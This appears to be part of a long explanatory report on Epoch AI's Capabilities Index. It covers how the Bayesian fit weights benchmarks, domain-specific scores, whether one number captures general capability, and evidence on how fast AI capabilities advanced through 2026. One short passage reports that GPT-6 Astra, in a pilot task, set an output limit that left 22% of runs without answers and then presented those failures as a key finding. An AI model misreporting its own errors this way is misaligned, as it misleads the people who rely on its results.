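#### How the fit treats noise

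Actual scores scatter around the curve because some models are unusually good at a particular kind of task and some results are luck. The Bayesian version estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so a test with erratic results has less influence.

It describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, then:

standard deviation = 2 × noise level × √(μ(1 − μ))

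With a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90%, and 2 points at 99%. A five-point error therefore counts for more near the top of the range than in the middle, whereas least squares weights both errors equally.

The fit starts with every capability and difficulty within a wide range equally likely. For slopes and noise levels, it estimates typical values from all the benchmarks together. A benchmark's own slope and noise estimates stay close to those values when it has only a few results, but can move further away when it has many.

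A beta distribution can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI records them as 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) raised this as a problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, less than two weeks after the new method came out.

The choice of cutoff can matter. Suppose a model gets a perfect score on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, and its expected score there could be either 90% or 95%. If Epoch AI recorded the perfect score as 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the evidence for 95% over 90% would be about 16 times as strong. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, those two expected scores are 3.6 ECI points apart. The model's other results limit the effect, but the data can't show which cutoff is right.

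#### What the intervals leave out

Epoch AI rescales the results of every draw to put the two anchors at 130 and 150, so the anchors have no interval even though their capability isn't known perfectly. The other models' intervals describe where they are relative to the anchors.

An error in the estimated distance between the anchors has a larger effect on the scores of models far from them. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is 24 points above GPT-5, which is more than the distance between the anchors. If the anchors were really 5% farther apart than estimated, but the estimated distance between Fable 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct, Fable 5.2's score would drop to about 172.

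### One model on two benchmarks

Epoch AI illustrates the role of the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. In WeirdML, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, and in ARC-AGI, they solve abstract visual puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
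| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a model scores 49% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. According to the table, the first score fits an ECI of 145 and the second an ECI of 150. Turning the formula around gives more exact values:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

WeirdML: 145.4 + ln(0.49 / 0.51) / 0.08 = 144.9

ARC-AGI: 145.4 + ln(0.72 / 0.28) / 0.21 = 149.9

The midpoint of the two estimates is 147.4, but the fit gives more weight to the ARC-AGI result. Near 50%, an error of 10 percentage points in the WeirdML score shifts its estimate by 5 ECI points. The same error in the ARC-AGI score shifts that estimate by only about 2, because ARC-AGI's curve is steeper.

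The best way to combine two measurements is to weight each by one divided by the square of its typical error. If the benchmarks are equally noisy, the ratio of the weights is about (0.21 / 0.08)², or 6.9. It is a bit lower here, about 6, because a model that scores around 70% on ARC-AGI has already reached a slightly flatter part of the curve. The joint estimate is then:

(1 × 144.9 + 6 × 149.9) / 7 = 149.2

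A model with an ECI of 149 should score about 57% on WeirdML and 68% on ARC-AGI. One model with that ECI scored 8 points lower on WeirdML and 4 points higher on ARC-AGI. The fit allows a larger error on WeirdML because its scores are a weaker indicator of capability.

A benchmark with noisier results gets less weight in the joint estimate. If ARC-AGI's results were twice as noisy as WeirdML's, ARC-AGI's weight would fall to a quarter of what it was, and the joint estimate would be about 148.

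Epoch AI says that the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, where "signal" means agreement with the other benchmarks. A test of something valuable but mostly unrelated to the rest would appear noisy or shallow in the fit and get little weight. The makers also choose which benchmarks to include, and a collection with many math tests will produce a measure of general capability that leans toward math.

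Epoch AI's FAQ adds that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. This is true for leading models, because easy tests are far below their level. For a small, weak model, GSM8K is much more informative than FrontierMath, on which the model would score about zero.

### Why old scores move

If new results show that a benchmark is harder than it seemed, every model with a score on it gets more credit for that score, even without new tests. Those models have scores on other benchmarks too, so the change also affects the difficulty estimates for those benchmarks and, through them, the ratings of other models.

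The anchors can also shift scores. Suppose GPT-5 does worse than expected on a newly added benchmark. Its estimated capability falls, but its ECI is fixed at 150, so the scores of other models go up.

Some scores have changed by more than the gaps people argue about. In the 2025 fit, OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of about 144. By September 2026, Epoch AI put it at 147, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, which excludes the old value. Part of the difference may come from a rule change, since the early index listed each effort setting separately.

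Claude Fable 5.1's ECI score rose from 164 in mid-September to 166 by October 23, when *The Epoch Brief* described the model as tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The change came before the switch to the Bayesian method. ECI scores are best compared within the same fit, because a score from an old article and one from the current leaderboard may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

#### Splitting a benchmark in two

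The ECI uses one average score per benchmark, no matter how many questions the benchmark has. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 questions and contributes a single score. If its makers had published it as two tests with 8,000 questions each, it would contribute two scores.

Ho and colleagues point out that such a split practically doubles a benchmark's weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. In the example above, splitting WeirdML into two halves with scores of 49% each would lower the joint estimate from 149.2 to about 148.7, assuming each half is as noisy as the whole.

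The Bayesian version doesn't necessarily fix this. Shorter tests are somewhat noisier, which reduces their weight. But much of the scatter comes from models being better or worse at a certain kind of task, which would affect both halves in the same way. The fit would still treat the halves as independent evidence.

Benchmark makers often have to choose whether to split a family of tests into separate benchmarks. The ECI counts FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and its Tier 4 as separate benchmarks, and does the same with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. There are good reasons to separate tests of different difficulty, but the number of entries a family gets depends partly on how its makers happened to publish it. Using results on individual questions would solve this problem if enough developers and testers released them.

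#### New benchmarks that are very hard

The fit can estimate a benchmark's difficulty well when some models score around 50%, but on a new, very hard benchmark, all the scores may be close to zero.

If a model with an ECI of 174 gets 2% on a brand-new benchmark and every other model gets less, the formula puts the benchmark's difficulty at about 193 if its slope is 0.21, or about 223 if its slope is 0.08. Scores near zero hardly distinguish between these possibilities, yet at a pace of, say, 15 points a year, models would reach 50% two years later in the second case. A forecast of when they will reach 50% is therefore mostly a guess about the benchmark's slope.

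Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The problem fades as models improve and score in the middle of the range. Until then, it distorts the models' capability scores less than the difficulty estimates, because a benchmark on which every model scores near zero provides little information about which models are ahead.

### Separate scores for math, software and cybersecurity

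Epoch AI also publishes versions of the ECI for particular domains. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, a math ECI of 170 and a software engineering ECI of 164. A math ECI of 170 means Astra did as well on math benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the calculation works for math and software:

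1. Take the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general fit and keep them fixed.
2. For each model, use only the scores on benchmarks in the domain, and find the capability that fits them best. This step uses the older least-squares method.
3. Rescale the results so that the two anchors have 130 and 150 in every domain.

Because of the third step, domain scores can't show either anchor's specialties. GPT-5 gets 150 in both math and software even if it is better at math. Other models' domain scores show their strengths relative to those of the anchors.

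A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get a score for that domain. To estimate the score's uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the calculation about 10,000 times. Each time, it takes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from a draw of the general fit and samples the model's results with replacement, so that some count more than once and others not at all.

This procedure is crude for a model with only two results, because half of the random picks contain both results and the other half contain one of them twice. If the scores of 49% and 72% from the example were a model's only results in a domain, its interval would run from one individual estimate to the other, about 145 to about 150, even without any uncertainty about the benchmarks.

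The cyber version needs an extra step because the general index contains hardly any cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI first runs a separate least-squares fit on the general collection plus 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. It then uses the difficulties and slopes from that fit in the same way as for math and software. Some models have many cyber results but too few other results, so they have a cyber ECI but no general one. The cyber scores can also lag behind updates to the general index.

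Plotting the math and software versions of the ECI over several years can't show which skill is improving faster. Suppose the general ECI of leading models rises by 13 points while their scores go from 20% to 80% on a math benchmark and from 37% to 63% on a software benchmark. The general fit then gives the math benchmark a slope of about 0.21 and the software benchmark a slope of about 0.08. When Epoch AI uses those slopes to convert the scores back into capability, both domains show a gain of 13 points.

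Models may have improved faster at math, or the math problems may have been closer together in difficulty. The scores fit either explanation, and the slope adjusts to compensate. Setting both anchors to the same values in every domain also ties each domain's pace of improvement to the general pace.

The domain versions can show a change relative to other models. If one model suddenly does much better on software benchmarks than its general level predicts, its software ECI will jump. Similarly, if a family of models that used to lag in math catches up, its math ECI will jump.

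## Does one number capture a model's general capability?

The ECI's fit gives every model a single capability score whether or not models have a general capability. If skill at math were unrelated to skill at coding, the fit would still produce a score, but it would be an average of unrelated skills. A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. It is more useful if it also predicts results on tasks outside the index.

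### How closely benchmarks agree

Models that rank high on one benchmark mostly rank high on others. Epoch AI calculated correlations between pairs of benchmarks in a subset where every pair shared at least five models. It compared the models' ranks instead of their raw scores, because scores on one benchmark may be close to saturation while scores on another have barely started to rise. The correlations were strong, and Epoch AI gives this as the reason for building a one-number index.

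Part of this agreement comes from comparing very different models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period have higher correlations.

The correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on how much the models differ in general capability. Suppose each benchmark result reflects a model's general capability plus a strength or weakness specific to that benchmark, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between two benchmarks is 10² / (10² + 3²), or about 0.92. Among leading models, where general capability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation between the same two benchmarks is 2² / (2² + 3²), or about 0.31.

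Ho and colleagues used R², the share of the variation in scores that predictions account for, to measure how well their one-number model reproduces the actual scores. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical error would be about 11 points at an R² of 0.71 and about 9 points at 0.81.

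That is good for such a simple model. But the model was fit to the same scores it predicts, so its predictions look more accurate than they would on new scores. The averages also leave out the benchmarks with the fewest results.

### Looking for a second dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find out how many dimensions a dataset has. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies the most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

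With only two benchmarks, say math and coding, that have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the first component is essentially the average of the two scores and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second is the difference between the scores, which shows whether a model is better at math or at coding, and accounts for the other 10%.

Psychologists have long used related methods on human test results. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this pattern. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used PCA to reduce language models' benchmark scores to a few dimensions, and related those dimensions to training compute.

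In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied PCA to the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A model therefore ranks high on this component by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks.

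The second component was much smaller. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
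| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level math | −0.26 |

A model with a high value is good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced math, relative to its general level. Burnham showed the table to a colleague, who recognized the pattern as Claude's. The five highest values all belonged to Claude models, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest all belonged to OpenAI models.

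Even random data produce some components that look larger than others, so Burnham compared the results with those from random datasets of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

The data may be too sparse to show smaller dimensions. PCA needs a complete table, so Burnham kept only models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. Such estimates tend to follow patterns already in the data, which probably makes the main component look a little stronger than it is.

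#### One ability, or many that rise together

Burnham describes two possible explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, their abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

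The difference matters for tasks that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a model with a high ECI should be good even at a task its developer never thought about. In the contingent world, a high ECI mainly shows that the developer has worked on many tasks, and the model could be much worse at one the developer overlooked.

Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced math. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also suggests the contingent world, though such training might improve other skills too. A better test would be an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark that developers had not prepared for. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

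### Where models depart from their overall score

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score the index predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models had positive residuals on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and negative ones on GeoBench. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a negative residual on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini models had positive ones on GeoBench. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things.

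Epoch AI's early ECI data include models with nearly identical overall scores and very different math results:

| Model | Early ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (no extended reasoning) | 138.6 | 40% | 6% |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 138.6 | 64% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 129.9 | 29% | 1% |

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the gap between 40% and 64% corresponds to about 5 ECI points, and the gap between 7% and 29% to about 8.5. The two Claude models must have made up the difference on other benchmarks. Someone who needed a model for competition math would have learned little from the overall score.

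Epoch AI's domain-specific scores show that the pattern lasted into 2026. These scores apply the general fit's benchmark difficulties to one subject at a time. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared several generations of Claude models in May. Most had a higher software engineering score than general score. Their math scores were lower than their general scores, but the gap may be closing, since it was under 1 point for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

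By September, specialization could reverse the order of the leading models. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. These domain strengths and weaknesses were at least as large as the gap between the models' general scores. The general score is much better at separating models from different years, which can be 20 or 30 points apart.

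#### Adding more dimensions

If one number is too few, an index could estimate several. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) does this with multidimensional item response theory. In a typical model of this kind, the ECI's formula becomes:

expected score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − d)

C₁ to C₄ are a model's abilities on four axes, a₁ to a₄ are how much a benchmark depends on each ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. A model could then be strong in one area and weak in another without the difference counting as noise.

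The extra detail requires more data. Ho and colleagues had about five scores for each number they estimated. With four axes, they would have had to estimate 906 numbers from the same data, with about one and a half scores for each. Bayesian methods can compensate with stronger assumptions about the likely values, but the results then depend more on those assumptions.

The four-axis project also adds human results, which are even harder to fit on a single scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty score can fit both. The ECI avoids this problem by comparing models only with each other. An ECI difficulty of 150 describes how hard a benchmark is for AI and may have little to do with how hard people find it.

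### Does the score predict anything outside the index?

#### The time horizon

When Ho and colleagues built the first version, METR's time horizon was not yet one of the inputs, so it could serve as an outside check. They took the models that had both measures, randomly picked about 60% of them, and fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. Then they used the line to predict the time horizons of the remaining 40%. On the paper's original scale, the result was:

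time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives about three hours. In today's ECI units, the formula implies that the time horizon doubles with every 4.5 points.

The combined score had an R² of 0.85, which compares well with individual benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97 but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. This is strange because it is a coding benchmark and METR's tasks are largely about software, and it suggests that R² is unreliable with samples this small. The combined score had about twice as many models as the best-performing individual benchmarks, but that still left only about ten for the check.

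The bigger weakness is that both measures involve a lot of programming, so both should rise when models get better at it, even if they improve at nothing else. The result is good evidence that the score predicts performance on long programming tasks, but weak evidence that it predicts performance on, say, contract negotiation.

Capability scores and time horizons both rose over the years in question, which also inflates the correlation. Even a model's release date would predict its time horizon fairly well. The random split doesn't remove this effect, because the models in the test group came out over the same period as those used to fit the line. A harder test would be to predict which of several models released in the same month has the longest time horizon.

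#### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output against Epoch's standards for its employees. A score of 100% means the work is good enough to hand the task over to AI.

In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that the test covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had similar ECI scores, both averaged 65%. According to Hong and colleagues, work of this quality from an employee would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

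Benchmarks with clear right answers rarely test for the kind of mistakes the models made. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on output length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. But it had become good enough at basic charts that the researchers dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in their daily work.

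The ECI matched results less closely in the next round, reported in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Fable. As before, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

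A 17-point gap between two models with about the same ECI shows that the score can miss large differences in practical usefulness. It doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better in general, because there are only a few tasks, they all come from one research organization, and people have to judge the results. The gap also fits the older finding that Claude models are unusually good at agentic work for their overall level.

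The two models ranked in the opposite order on a test with different tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields that they consider especially valuable for frontier AI, including chip design, biology, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite a poor result in software engineering. A near-tie on a general index may be a reasonable summary of two models that each win by a wide margin on different work, but those margins matter more to someone choosing between them.

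### Are all the points the same size?

Even if a score ranks models correctly, it may not show whether progress is speeding up. That requires each point to represent the same amount of improvement at every level. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Test scores usually show which of two models is more capable, but not by how much. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test is probably better at math than one who gets 4, but not necessarily 50% better.

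The size of the gaps between ECI scores depends on the choice of a logistic curve, although other curves fit the benchmark scores about as well. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, improving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and improving from 50% to 88% counts as two. Similarly, traditional IQ tests rank people and then convert the ranks to a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only by convention.

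Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor issue, because it mostly affects small differences between models. ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the overall results would be much the same with another curve.

#### Benchmarks change along with the models

The more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their time. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty than the last, models could still go from 20% to 80% on a new benchmark every year. The fit can account for this by giving the newer benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if the benchmarks' curves all have the same basic shape and differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

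A change in what the benchmarks cover can also look like a change in the rate of progress. If models gain 10 points a year in reasoning and none in general knowledge, an index that weights the two equally rises by 5 points a year. If new benchmarks then raise the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 8 points a year, even though the models are improving at the same rate as before.

Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the acceleration that both the ECI and METR's time horizon show in 2024. Models trained to reason at length appeared around the same time as many new benchmarks for math, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the regularization that pulls slopes together. METR's tests combine very short software tasks with longer ones, and their trend bends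 close to the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. The two measures may therefore both show an acceleration because they share a flaw.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Both trends would also bend if models really did start improving faster at reasoning, so the timing alone can't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* itself cautions that the speedup may not extend much beyond programming and math.

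School testing has the same difficulty when researchers link tests for different grades to follow children's progress. Older children's gains can appear to shrink or grow depending on the statistical method. The ECI is an attempt at something similar with far less data than a test for people, which may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers.

#### Hours are not units of capability either

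The time horizon has the same problem, even though it has a real zero and a familiar unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that if hours were units of capability, this gain of 426 minutes from a single update would be a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

Plotting the logarithm of the time horizon avoids this strange conclusion and produces a trend much like the ECI's. The table extends the rough rule from the ECI's launch, one doubling of the time horizon per 5 points, to a wider range, with the time horizon at an ECI of 130 set to 1:

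| ECI | Time horizon | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | – |
| 140 | 4 | 3 |
| 150 | 16 | 12 |
| 160 | 64 | 48 |
| 170 | 256 | 192 |

The same models, gaining 10 ECI points a year, appear to improve steadily in the first column and explosively in the second.

#### Epoch AI's answer

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, but says in its FAQ that other things people care about need not change linearly with ECI points. It also says that the steepness of a trend has no meaning by itself, but that a change in steepness indicates faster or slower progress.

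In the formula, "linear" means that a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever level the model starts from. The odds are the model's expected score divided by one minus that score. The factor is about 8 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and about 2.2 on one with a slope of 0.08. A point is therefore well defined in terms of benchmark results, but the formula doesn't show whether equal multiples of the odds represent equal improvements in capability.

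Epoch AI's answer therefore works for the time horizon. A straight ECI trend and an exponential time horizon are consistent because hours need not be proportional to points. The answer is much weaker for acceleration. If a point at 160 represents less improvement than a point at 130, the trend could steepen without any real speedup. Calling the scale linear assumes that a point represents the same improvement everywhere on it.

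The objection doesn't rule out every conclusion about speed. Stretching the scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't create a sharp bend at a particular date. If there is a sharp bend, something specific must have changed around then, such as the mix of benchmarks. Researchers can check whether the mix is responsible by repeating the fit with different sets of benchmarks.

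Comparisons over the same part of the scale don't need equal units. If one company's models took 10 months to go from 150 to 160 and another's took 14, the first company covered that distance faster, however large the points are. Stretching the scale also doesn't change a finding that one model is six months behind another, because the lag depends on when the leader reached the same level.

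## What have the indices shown about the pace of progress?

The best score on the ECI has risen throughout the index's history, and sometime in 2024 it began to rise about twice as fast. The exact date is uncertain, and so is whether progress is still speeding up. Studies of the pace of progress mostly look at frontier models, meaning those that had the highest score when they came out.

### A bend in April 2024

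Ho and colleagues fitted a two-piece line to the capability of frontier models over time and used a computer to find the bend that fit best, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. On the current ECI scale, those rates are about 8 and about 16 points a year.

Epoch AI did the same with the ECI itself, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the change in pace, fitted the best slopes before and after each one, and chose the date with the smallest squared errors, April 8, 2024. The pace rose from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it.

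These figures are imprecise. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimated speedups fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and 90% of the estimated dates for the bend fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

A line that is free to bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the pace changed. Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalize a model for each extra number it has to estimate. Lower scores are better, and the bent line scored 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. It also did better in about 90% of the resamples on AIC and 80% on BIC. That is decent evidence against a constant pace. But Epoch AI didn't test the bent line against a smooth curve that steepens gradually, so this analysis can't rule out a slow acceleration without a turning point.

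### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. They simulated benchmarks that get harder at a steady rate and models that improve along a straight line until a bend, where the rate changes. They then generated scores, ran the usual fit and checked whether the slope after the estimated bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

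With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while the size of the speedup made surprisingly little difference.

The researchers also ran the detector on data with no speedup. It still reported a speedup 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

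An alarm from such a detector is weak evidence. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled its pace, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40%, even if the detector never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

The high error rate is not surprising, because few models set records. Since September 2024, a model has set a new record about every seven or eight weeks. Two to three months of data therefore usually contain one or two new points, and a single unusually good model can change the slope of the trend line.

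Evidence for the 2024 bend comes from the years of data since then and from similar results in METR's time horizon, as well as from the detector's alarm. That alarm would not have gone off at a threshold of 2, since 1.95 falls just short. The size of the speedup in the time horizon varies with the analysis. METR's own figures imply that the time horizon began to grow about 1.75 times as fast in 2024, while Epoch AI's two-piece fit gives 1.4 times, with the bend in October.

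### A jump, then a faster straight line

In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, used it to predict the performance of models released in the following months, then repeated the test with later cutoffs. A curve that fits the quirks of past data rather than the underlying trend does badly on this test.

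Epoch AI examined the pace of progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had sped up on the first three. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

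The WeirdML index showed no speedup, and a single straight line fit it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The difference may also arise because WeirdML's tasks stayed the same, while Lewis suspects that new benchmarks produced part of the bend in the other measures. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to tell which explanation is right, or even to be very confident that there was no bend.

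By September 2026, Epoch AI had enough new models to estimate separate trend lines, which rose 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. The line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the other on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first of them. At the slower rate, a gain of that size would have taken about nine months.

The jump probably explains why the two-piece fit bends in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. The fit's two pieces have to meet, so it can't show a jump and has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores. Epoch AI's two separate lines, when extended backward, cross in February 2024, close to where the two-piece fit bends. April 2024 is therefore a poor guide to when the change happened.

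#### Is progress still accelerating?

The public scores up to the summer of 2026 look more like a one-time change to a faster pace than a continuing acceleration. The best ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

This doesn't settle the question. In the April report, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted new models almost as well as the two lines did, and a gentle curve is hard to tell from a straight line over such a short period. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. The ECI had not shown a slowdown by November.

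The evidence for a speedup may depend on unreleased models. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speedup when it included Anthropic's internal models, but Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a single step up, with no change in the rate, could explain the public models alone.

### The latest scores and what the trends predicted

These are some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, with the value of the fitted line for reasoning models on each release date:

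| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 141.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 162.0 |

After Fable 5, there were no new records in the data for the rest of the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored 161 and 162. By the end of August the best score was almost 3 points below the line, and someone checking that week might have concluded that progress was slowing. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and scored 166, almost exactly on the line.

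Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a similar increase. On version 4.3 of its index, Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out two months earlier.

The next test of the trend was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026. Earlier analyses imply these values for the middle of that month:

| Basis of the forecast | Best ECI in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, extended | 146 |
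| Ho and colleagues' average pace of 0.55 units a year, starting from GPT-5 | 167 |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, extended | 168 (90% interval 164–174) |
| Epoch AI's pace after the 2024 bend, starting from GPT-5 | 170 |

Progress has clearly been faster than the old pace of 6 points a year. At that pace, the best model of November 2026 would have been weaker than GPT-5 was in August 2025.

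Fable 5.2 is also above all the newer forecasts, at the very top of the range that Epoch AI considered likely. The forecasts and the score come from different versions of the index, so this may not reflect a new acceleration. Epoch AI changed to the Bayesian method in early November, and GPT-6 Astra, which had 166 in September, has 169 on the new scale. If the change raised Fable 5.2's score by the same 3 points, the model would have scored about 171 on the old scale, well inside the range. To find out whether the pace has changed, Epoch AI would have to redraw the trend using scores from the new fit for every model.

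Straight-line forecasts from these data have tended to be too low. Ho and colleagues tested a forecast made as of September 2024, just before reasoning models spread, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. They say they chose this date because it was the hardest case. They forecast a capability of 4.4 units for October 2028, which converts to an ECI of about 192. Starting from 174, the frontier could slow to 9 or 10 points a year and still reach that score by then.

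### METR's update of November 2026

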